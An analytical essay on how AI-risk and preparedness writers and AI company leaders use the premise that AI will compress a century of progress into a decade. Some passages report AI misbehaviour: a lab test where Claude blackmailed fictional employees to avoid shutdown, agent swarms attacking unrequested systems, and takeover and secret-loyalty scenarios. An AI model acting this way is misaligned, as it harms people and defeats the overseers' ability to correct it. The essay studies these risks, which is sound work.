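# How AI-risk and preparedness writing uses the premise of rapidly accelerated progress

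## The claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade

The acceleration premise is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will make science and technology advance many times faster than they do now, typically about ten times. It is best known as "a century in a decade". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought that is mostly a warning, makes the claim about technology as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in December 2026 that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress if there is enough computing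 power to run it.

Smith (2026) recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* that only a few years ago respected researchers thought science was slowing down, because the easy discoveries had been made and each new one took more people to find. If a shortage of researchers limits progress, AI that can do their work would increase the supply. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, whereas a trained AI model can run in millions of copies, each working at what Amodei estimates to be 10 to 100 times human speed.

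"A century of progress" needs a measure because nobody can simply count discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse use total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They assume it normally grows about 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity reaches roughly three and a half times its starting level after a hundred years. Achieving the same rise in ten years would require growth of about 13% a year.

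MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the claim averages progress over all fields. They point out that a century of progress could therefore happen in a decade with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Amodei's forecast is specifically about biology and medicine, so the broader claim could prove right even if his proved wrong.

### Arrival, improvement, science and adoption

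People who say AI will change everything within ten years usually conflate four claims: when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, how fast AI will improve after that, how fast science and technology will advance, and how fast society will adopt the results. AGI means AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people can do. The acceleration premise is only the third claim, about science and technology.

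The more careful writers leave the arrival date open. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI above Nobel-prize level in most fields, running as millions of fast copies. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he counted his 5 to 10 years from its arrival, whenever that might be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research labour within two decades, but their decade also begins soon after that point, and they say explicitly that they do not mean the ten years from 2025. A late arrival of AGI would therefore make the premise less urgent without refuting it. The open date also makes the premise hard to test in the meantime, since ordinary progress before AGI arrives is only weak evidence against it.

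Once AI can do AI research, it could enter a feedback loop in which AI finds better ways to build AI, the better AI finds still better ways, and the gains keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of such accelerating progress at roughly even. They still think a century of progress in a decade is likely, because they think the growth in AI research labour would be enough without the loop. AI companies are betting on the loop anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as making "closing the loop" its core business plan.

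Fast improvement in AI does not guarantee fast science. In mathematics, candidate solutions take almost no effort to check, so an AI system can generate a great many and keep the ones that work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of an answer. In *AI in Science*, a survey of more than 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), respondents said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

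Adoption also takes time. In Altman's own example, AI might find a drug candidate within weeks, but trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval would still come before any patient took it. Some of the delay is due to scheduling. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

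People disagree about how much slow uptake matters. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls a few years of it "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. That seems fair for predicting what the world eventually looks like, but those few years may be most of what matters to someone who is ill now, or to a government trying to write a rule before the next invention arrives.

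### Three explosions

Writers on the subject also describe three different kinds of "explosion". An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, caused by abundant AI research labour. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-sustaining growth of physical production once AI and robots replace human labour. The acceleration premise amounts to a forecast of a technology explosion.

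Rapid progress in AI would not necessarily bring equally rapid progress in technology or industry. If AI systems redesigned their own training and became a thousand times more capable within a year, that would be an intelligence explosion. But laboratories would have no more benches or bigger particle accelerators than before, and cells would divide at the same speed, so there might be little progress outside mathematics and software. Even if discoveries did accelerate, yielding better batteries, new alloys and a working design for a fusion plant, the same number of builders would still have to build the plant. That would be a technology explosion without an industrial one. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Hadshar and Davidson, starts from the premise that "super smart" AI is not enough to transform the world quickly unless it also speeds up physical production, with robot factories that build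 more robot factories.

The three do not have to come in that order, either. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AGI exists but that there is no other new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that an economy with robots in place of workers, using 2017 production methods, could double its physical output roughly every year. Today's economy cannot grow that fast because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of their investment on replacing worn-out equipment. An economy that manufactures its own workers could reinvest far more of its output. Growth would start more slowly because few such robots exist yet, and Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to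 take several years.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible result using growth theory. They find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Someone who doubts the acceleration premise could therefore still have reason to expect an economic upheaval from AGI. Conversely, many new inventions could appear while the output of steel and houses kept growing at its usual pace for years.

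### One premise, several conclusions

Leaders of AI companies use the premise to explain both why they build the technology and why it worries them. Amodei followed his hopeful essay with a warning, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Altman also argued for a cap on the intelligence of AI systems in the interview where he spoke of a thousand years of progress in one year. In a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he calls this a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist.

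Preparedness writers, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse and, earlier, Holden Karnofsky in his "most important century" essays, use the premise of accelerated progress to argue that people should prepare now for many hard and perhaps irreversible decisions. National-security writers argue that a country with even a short lead in AI could gain a decisive military advantage, so its government should take charge of the work. Others argue for going faster because people die and benefits are lost when a useful technology comes late. Some people reject the premise because they expect modest gains from AI or regard talk of imminent AGI as hype.

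People who agree that AI is progressing extremely fast can disagree about whether it is dangerous. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the speakers into "boosters" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, "doomers" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will end the world, and "realists" such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Doomers agree with realists that AI poses serious risks, which boosters dispute, and with boosters that AI is progressing extremely fast, which realists dispute. One commenter objected that the scheme left out the heads of the big AI laboratories, who publicly call the technology dangerous but are still keen to develop it. This omission matters because the warnings resemble the laboratory heads' forecasts more than anyone else's.

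The arguments that use the premise share a simple form:

1. AI will speed up progress about tenfold.
2. If progress speeds up tenfold, then X.
3. Therefore X.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from the premise of accelerated progress that human decision-making will struggle to keep up, and that preparation is therefore urgent. The national-security writers conclude that small leads will become large ones. Binder gives the arithmetic for industry, where a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year. Writers concerned with the harm of delay conclude that each year of postponement puts off about ten ordinary years' worth of cures. The company leaders conclude that the benefits and dangers both grow very large, so somebody careful ought to build AI.

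These groups can agree completely on the first line. They disagree about the second, and more evidence for the first will not settle that disagreement. Persuading an opponent of delay that progress will speed up tenfold will not make that person more cautious, and will probably make them less cautious.

The second line also brings in conflicting assumptions about adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if every historical process sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. Their worry depends on technology speeding up while people and institutions stay slow. The argument from the harm of delay depends on hospitals, factories and regulators more or less keeping up, because new drugs save lives only once they reach patients.

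Disputing the first line is more efficient because it removes this support for all the conclusions at once, though any of them might still be true for other reasons. Binder complains that most economists do this and never reach the second line. His example is a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, which he says amounts to assuming that AI stays at its 2023 level.

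A warning about AI may gain or lose credibility by resting on a claim that the technology's builders also make. Forethought's newsletter version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what is coming in Amodei's words, as "a country of geniuses in a data center". A company can hardly dismiss a warning when its own chief executive has published the main factual premise. But the chief executive also has a commercial interest in people believing that premise, and Amodei himself wrote that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists".

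It matters a good deal whether the people who warn about AI have their own reasons for expecting such rapid progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a calculation that anyone can check without trusting a company's word, and if it holds up, it matters little who else favors the conclusion. But if the people who warn about AI companies mostly adopted the belief from them, the two groups' agreement should count as one piece of evidence rather than two, and the warnings help advertise the companies' product.

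## The "most important century" argument

The acceleration premise is older than the AI companies, so the people who warn about AI did not originally get it from them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could start a feedback loop that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

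Good wrote mainly about machines that improve machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to technology in general. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he expected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, would speed up progress in all other fields. That same year he wrote about what humanity loses when technology is delayed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined how the first project to build such a system might gain control of the world.

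Holden Karnofsky developed this material into a longer argument in 2021. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI could set off an explosion of progress within decades, and that whoever or whatever ends up most powerful could then run civilisation for a very long time. He had practical reasons for writing it, explaining in an interview that year, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that Open Philanthropy was already basing very large decisions about money and talent on this hypothesis.

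### Why growth cannot stay as it is

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year throughout living memory. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates how long that could last. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, which is less time than farming civilisations have already existed, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

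A commenter on the forum version of *This Can't Go On* found the link between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure". GDP measures value, and a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky reports in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that several readers asked why creativity could not keep improving life without using more material. He had already granted that this was imaginable, but only if life changed far more than it has in all of history. That answer is enough for his argument, because business as usual ends whether growth slows or the world becomes unrecognisable.

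However, the calculation gives no reason to expect this soon. Another 500 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 20,000 times larger, which is still far below any limit set by the number of atoms. But the calculation does mean that steady growth is not a safe default assumption. Karnofsky sees stagnation, collapse and explosion as the alternatives. In an explosion, the economy might double every year, and it would reach the same limits within about 250 years.

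Karnofsky thinks explosive economic growth would fit the historical trend. Growth seems to have sped up over the past 5,000 years, and when David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the data, the curve reached infinity this century. Karnofsky takes that to mean the fastest growth physically possible. He concedes that researchers still dispute whether this is the right curve. He also acknowledges that growth has been roughly constant for the last few hundred years, so he needs to explain why the acceleration stopped and what could restart it.

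### From the Duplicator to PASTA

Karnofsky's explanation is that, for most of history, more food led to more children, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. His summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Eight people have eight ideas, and each idea increases the food supply by half. Food grows from eight units to 205, enough to feed 205 people, who then have 205 ideas.

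Growth accelerates if the growth rate of output Y is proportional to population and population is proportional to output. Then dY/dt = aY², where a is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that 10, and output reaches infinity after 80 years. With a fixed population, the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time.

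The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population.

Karnofsky imagines restoring the loop with the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person. Each copy is an adult with all the original's skills. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and some could take up physics. More output would pay for more copies, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks the economy could then double every year or even every month, instead of every few decades.

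Nobody can build a Duplicator, but software is easy to copy. Karnofsky first considers "digital people", detailed simulations of human minds that run on computers. He then drops the requirement that the minds be human and considers PASTA, his "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which is AI that does all the human work of research. The loop only requires that this AI produce ideas and that more output fund more of the AI, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do.

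The argument works only if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Robert Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that it may not, given the apparent slowdown in science. Karnofsky replied that over the last fifty years the extra researchers and the extra difficulty have roughly cancelled out, and that AI would add enough researchers to outweigh the difficulty. This may well be right, but it is a guess about the relative size of the two effects, and he estimated neither.

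### What the century might decide

Karnofsky thinks PASTA could soon lead to digital people or to something equally strange. Humans as we know them might then no longer be the main force in the world. A civilisation made of software could live wherever computers run, so it could spread through the galaxy more easily than humans. It might also be very stable, which could be good or bad.

*Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* separates two claims and gives a probability for each if something like PASTA arrives by 2100. The more modest claim, at 50% or more, is that this century is humanity's best chance to influence what comes after it. The bolder claim, at 25% or more, is that this century will fix the values of a galaxy-wide civilisation for billions of years.

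In 2021 he put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on a method called biological anchors, which estimates the computation needed to train such AI by comparison with human brains and with evolution. If we treat his two-thirds as the chance of PASTA, multiplying it by his conditional estimates gives at least a one-in-three chance for the modest claim and one in six for the bold one. He described the numbers as rough and said he had chosen the phrase "most important century" as a wake-up call. He acknowledged that no expert consensus supported his claims, because no field of experts studied the question.

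In the 2021 interview, Karnofsky suggested that much of the case might hold even if the chance were only 0.1%. Stakes this large can outweigh a low probability, but only for someone who knows which actions help, and he repeatedly says that he mostly does not know.

By July 2025 Karnofsky was estimating how fast progress would be once AI could individually match human AI researchers. He saw about a 50% chance that the next six to twelve months would then bring as much AI progress as several earlier years. In February 2026 he reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the leaders of Anthropic, where he now works, saw a reasonable probability of crossing the highest thresholds in the company's old safety policy within two years. One of those thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. That timeline suggests a much shorter wait for transformative AI than his 2021 forecasts did, although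 crossing the threshold is not the same as building it.

### How much AI has to automate

Karnofsky published supplements on two weak points in the series. One was that he had said too little about how complete the automation must be.

This is a serious gap, because the runaway result assumes that AI fully automates innovation. If AI did nine-tenths of research work instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go only ten times faster. That would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, but it would not keep an economy doubling faster and faster. If people had to do a third of the work, research would only triple in speed. The acceleration premise can therefore hold even if people still do some of the work, but Karnofsky's explosion requires almost full automation.

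Computer chips could be another bottleneck. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky imagined an AI company that suddenly hires a million copies of its best few dozen researchers. Sceptics expect little to happen, because the company would have no additional chips for experiments. Karnofsky answered that companies already pay extraordinary sums for such researchers, even though a new employee brings no chips. He added that a company with plenty of talent and few chips would reorganise to look for more efficient methods and experiments that need less computing.

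The high salaries show that one more top researcher is worth a lot today, when such people are scarce, but they are weak evidence of how much the millionth would be worth. Karnofsky seems to see this, since he is sure that AI research would speed up but gives only even odds of a true explosion. He would still be worried without one, because AI could speed up research on weapons or robots and give somebody a big advantage.

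### Whether anyone could fix the future

The other weak point is lock-in, a state in which rulers, values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Karnofsky admitted that he could have done more to explain how AI would cause it. Every empire so far has changed or fallen, which gives some reason to doubt that lock-in would happen.

He answers by going through the reasons regimes fall and describing how technology could remove them. One reason is that rulers die, but digital people would not have to age or die. Societies also change over time, though whoever controls a virtual environment could program it to reset whenever a different leader or religion became dominant. In 2025 he added two routes to that kind of power. A head of state could use AI to get far ahead of other countries militarily, then have digital versions of himself supervise everyone forever. Or someone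 at an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to them, and a government could later put that AI in charge of its army.

These stories explain how a ruler might survive old age, disloyal soldiers and hidden dissent. They explain less well how he would get rid of foreign rivals who have similar technology, or why nobody would ever change the settings, on purpose or by accident. Karnofsky also thinks it more likely than not that humanity and its descendants will never spread across the galaxy.

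The modest version of his claim does not depend on lock-in. If AI systems with aims of their own took control from humans this century, that would be a catastrophe whether or not their rule lasted for billions of years. A reader who finds lock-in far-fetched can still accept his reasons for care, but no longer has a reason to rank this century above all later ones.

### Caution and competition

People who accept this whole argument can still favor opposite responses. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* Karnofsky describes a "caution" frame and a "competition" frame.

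In the caution frame, the danger lies in how people build PASTA. The worst outcome is misaligned AI, which pursues goals incompatible with human ones. It would be almost as bad if rival countries had the advanced technology and raced to multiply and expand, perhaps by war. It would be better if they negotiated, and best if they put off every irreversible step until people had thought about what they want. Someone with this view would try to improve trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI.

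In the competition frame, the main concern is who gets PASTA first. If an authoritarian government would use it to entrench itself, more careful people should get it before that government does. That means investing more in AI in freer countries and supporting AI companies whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely.

Which frame is right depends a lot on how hard it is to make AI safe. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. If the problem is easy, who wins matters most, but if it is very hard, speed makes everything worse and the winner's good intentions hardly matter.

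Karnofsky took both the caution and competition frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought people enjoy helping the good guys win and are too sure who the good guys are. He also thought speeding up an AI company is exciting and lucrative in a way that caution is not. In a later post on Cold Takes, he described a person who hears how powerful AI could become and rushes to build it first. The premise can prompt this reaction no matter how carefully a writer words the warning.

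Karnofsky has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that he is "not exactly a neutral party", since he is also married to the company's president. Wiblin notes that the marriage gives him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success. Under the terms of his own essay, supporting a careful company in the race counts as competition advice. Yet he says he would prefer AI to move more slowly, and that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development.

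Karnofsky reconciles these positions by arguing that most of Anthropic's competitors do not want to slow down at all, whereas many people worried about AI think everyone in the industry would like to slow down and races only because the others do. He thinks these competitors would welcome Anthropic's departure and carry on. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

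This reasoning influenced Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that should accompany more capable models. Karnofsky led the revision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection in a post, writing that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone and that the 2023 proposal for such policies, which he helped develop, contained an exception for this case. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that he had been so consistent, citing his earlier report on "if-then commitments".

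His claim about the other companies may be true, and outsiders can partly check it against what those companies do. But it is also the belief that best suits someone in his position, and in 2021 he warned about the appeal of such beliefs.

### What remains of "adopted from industry"

Karnofsky finished his series in September 2021, according to the bibliographic entry for its last part, *Call to vigilance*. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which made "a century in a decade" a familiar company forecast, came out three years later, so people who warn about AI did not simply pick up the premise from company leaders' essays.

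But people in the industry also influenced Karnofsky's argument. In his acknowledgements, he claims almost no originality and says a huge amount of his thinking came from Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. He also names Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as very influential. His wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, read the earliest drafts. Damon Binder, who later calculated how fast a robot economy could grow, commented on drafts too. Tom Davidson, whose report on explosive growth Karnofsky used, later co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*.

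Money and staff also moved between the groups. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, which Karnofsky discusses in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that Open Philanthropy's research team summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He joined that team in 2019, later led it, and left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

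The premise came from a small circle of people, some of whom went on to run AI companies while others funded or wrote the warnings, so it was not adopted from industry. That description better fits the more recent vocabulary, some of which Forethought borrowed from Amodei. Because the premise came from one circle, agreement between Karnofsky and Amodei is weak confirmation of it, whichever of them had the idea first. The growth models are better evidence.

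## AI company leaders who draw both promise and warning from rapid progress

Amodei presents his two long essays as a pair. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a world that has already dealt with the dangers of AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the dangers. Both use the same definition of powerful AI, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Together they argue that AI able to cure most diseases within ten years could also do enormous damage in that time.

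### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei draws on economics to argue that extra intelligence may add little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

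Biology faces most of these limits too, but he still expects a large speed-up, because he thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR. He believes that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began small, with little support. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

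This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, which helps with the next. The 25-year delay looks avoidable partly because everyone now knows which bacterial oddity was worth studying. If major discoveries account for half of all progress in biology and the other half kept its old pace, making them ten times as often would speed up the whole field only 5.5 times. That would give 55 years of progress in a decade, still within Amodei's range of 50 to 100 but near the bottom. He gets the higher figure by assuming that the remaining progress mostly follows from the big discoveries.

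Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. Some discoveries require earlier ones, and experiments take time because cells need days to grow, animal studies take months and human trials take years. Almost everything would also have to work the first time. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if each research project takes a minimum amount of time but there is no limit to how many can run at once. Suppose that a cure needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. Even a very intelligent AI could not produce that cure in one year, but it could finish thousands of such projects in parallel within five years.

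Amodei worries less about clinical trials than one might expect. He thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. At about a year per drug, a decade leaves room for several attempts. Amodei calls this rapid progress the "compressed 21st century". Treatments for ageing fit the schedule least well, and he admits that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan in that period, they might not know it yet.

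Amodei raises two themes of the later essay in footnotes. In one, he says this pace is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". In the other, he expects AI to help build better AI, but less than people imagine, because the other limits still apply. By January 2026 he gave this feedback loop much more weight, writing that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work and might be only a year or two from building its successor without human help.

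### The country of geniuses as a security problem

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They take ten cognitive actions for every one anyone else can. He asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about, and gives five answers. His reasons show how far each answer depends on speed, though he does not sort them by cause.

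| Risk | What the adviser would fear | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The country has hostile aims of its own | Capability |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists hire some of the geniuses | Capability, with exceptions |
| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator or a company controls the country | Capability compared with rivals, which speed can widen |
| Economic disruption | The country puts people out of work and concentrates wealth | Both |
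| Indirect effects | New technology changes life too quickly | Mostly speed |

Amodei worries about autonomy because AI training is unreliable. In one laboratory test, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. He considers highly intelligent, persistent and poorly controlled systems dangerous, though he does not think disaster is inevitable. Such systems would be dangerous even if they took fifty years to arrive, but developers would have longer to find the faults.

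The danger of people misusing AI for destruction also depends mainly on its capability. The skill and the desire to release a plague rarely occur in the same person, but an AI system could supply the skill by patiently guiding a beginner through each step, without any new science. Mirror life is an exception, because its danger does rest on the acceleration premise. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, so perhaps nothing on Earth could digest it, and it might crowd out other life. A 2024 scientific report said that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that a sufficiently powerful AI could find out how to do so much sooner.

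For someone trying to seize power, the gap between their AI and everyone else's matters most. If each generation of AI designs the next, the leader might pull further ahead. That would require AI to improve rapidly, but not science generally.

Amodei gives four reasons to expect unusual trouble in the labour market, one of which is the speed of AI progress. AI can also do so many kinds of mental work that a displaced worker may find no similar job. It seems to overtake less able workers first, whatever their profession, and developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for people. He says speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery.

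He brings in a century of progress "compressed into a decade" only when he discusses indirect effects. His first example is rapid progress in biology, which might greatly lengthen lives or make people more intelligent, but might also make them unstable. His other two examples are unhealthy dependence on AI and the loss of human purpose. Either could happen at almost any pace of progress once people live alongside such capable machines.

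Amodei's hopes therefore depend much more on the acceleration premise than his warnings do. Someone who thinks slow experiments will hold science back would have to reject most of the compressed century, but could still accept most of the five risks.

Speed does make all of them harder to manage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses.

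The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei still understates the role of speed. Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the geniuses would immediately start improving AI, so it makes little sense to plan for years alongside a country whose abilities stay fixed. If he is right, the adviser's report would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

### The case for building what one warns about

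Amodei runs one of the companies building what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His best defence of this work draws on several of his essays. In January 2026 he argued, much as Karnofsky does, that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, because the method is simple. He added that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

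Amodei also thinks the danger depends on who builds AI and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can train a model carefully, look inside it and hold it back if something seems wrong. If somebody is going to build AI anyway, he thinks it is better for careful people to be among the builders.

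A careful company may also influence the others. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in it. Being at the frontier also gives safety researchers something useful to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

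The promised cures do little to support this defence. In 2024 Amodei explained that he mostly talked about risks because market forces would probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could change the risks. If so, many of the cures would probably arrive without Anthropic too. The company has to justify itself by making AI safer than it would otherwise be, and its good example has to outweigh the pressure it puts on competitors to hurry.

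Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that it does. He thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its haste as well as its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. But the point about second place is strong, because it separates building advanced AI from trying to be first.

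### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, goes further and reads Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* as an argument for acceleration. He admires Amodei for speaking openly about the risks, but finds it alarming that Amodei insists on pushing ahead with more capable AI after listing so many dangers.

Häggström also objects to how Amodei treats more pessimistic writers. Amodei complains that some sound like religion or science fiction, and Häggström asks how anyone could discuss a country of geniuses in a datacenter without sounding like science fiction. Many pessimists argue that a very capable AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei answers that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such tidy stories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory experience refutes the theory,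 Amodei should explain how.

Amodei's partial explanation is that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training data and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. Mowshowitz counters that the pessimists' theory never required a single goal, since power is just as useful to an AI with a hundred goals. This seems right, so Amodei's observation weakens one version of the theory but does not answer the general worry.

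Häggström's most basic objection is that nobody should build superintelligence until a solid majority of the world's population agrees to it. The defence that somebody else would build it anyway may show that Anthropic makes people safer, but not that they agreed to take the risk.

In January, Amodei recommended denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries for a few years, so that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He did not ask anyone to speed up, so "acceleration" is not quite the right word for his position. But he also called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Because AI was already improving rapidly, Häggström had reason to think this came close to endorsing full speed.

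In September, Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI progress. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

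Anthropic's CEO proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but spend longer making them safe, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he added a call for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for an upcoming model to improve security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

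Amodei concedes much of Häggström's point about speed, but less of his point about consent. He writes that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate and that society must have a say in how people use AI, while Häggström wants people to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

### Altman's version

Altman also combines promise with warning. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Three months later, Altman forecast up to a thousand years of progress in one year and called for a cap on AI's intelligence.

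Altman and Amodei disagree, however, about how fast science could advance. The low end of Altman's forecast is a hundred years of progress in one year, and Amodei was "very skeptical" of even that pace in 2024. Amodei has the better argument for fields that need laboratory work, because more computing power does not make cells grow faster or experiments succeed the first time. Altman's figure is more plausible for mathematics and software.

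### Testimony from an interested party

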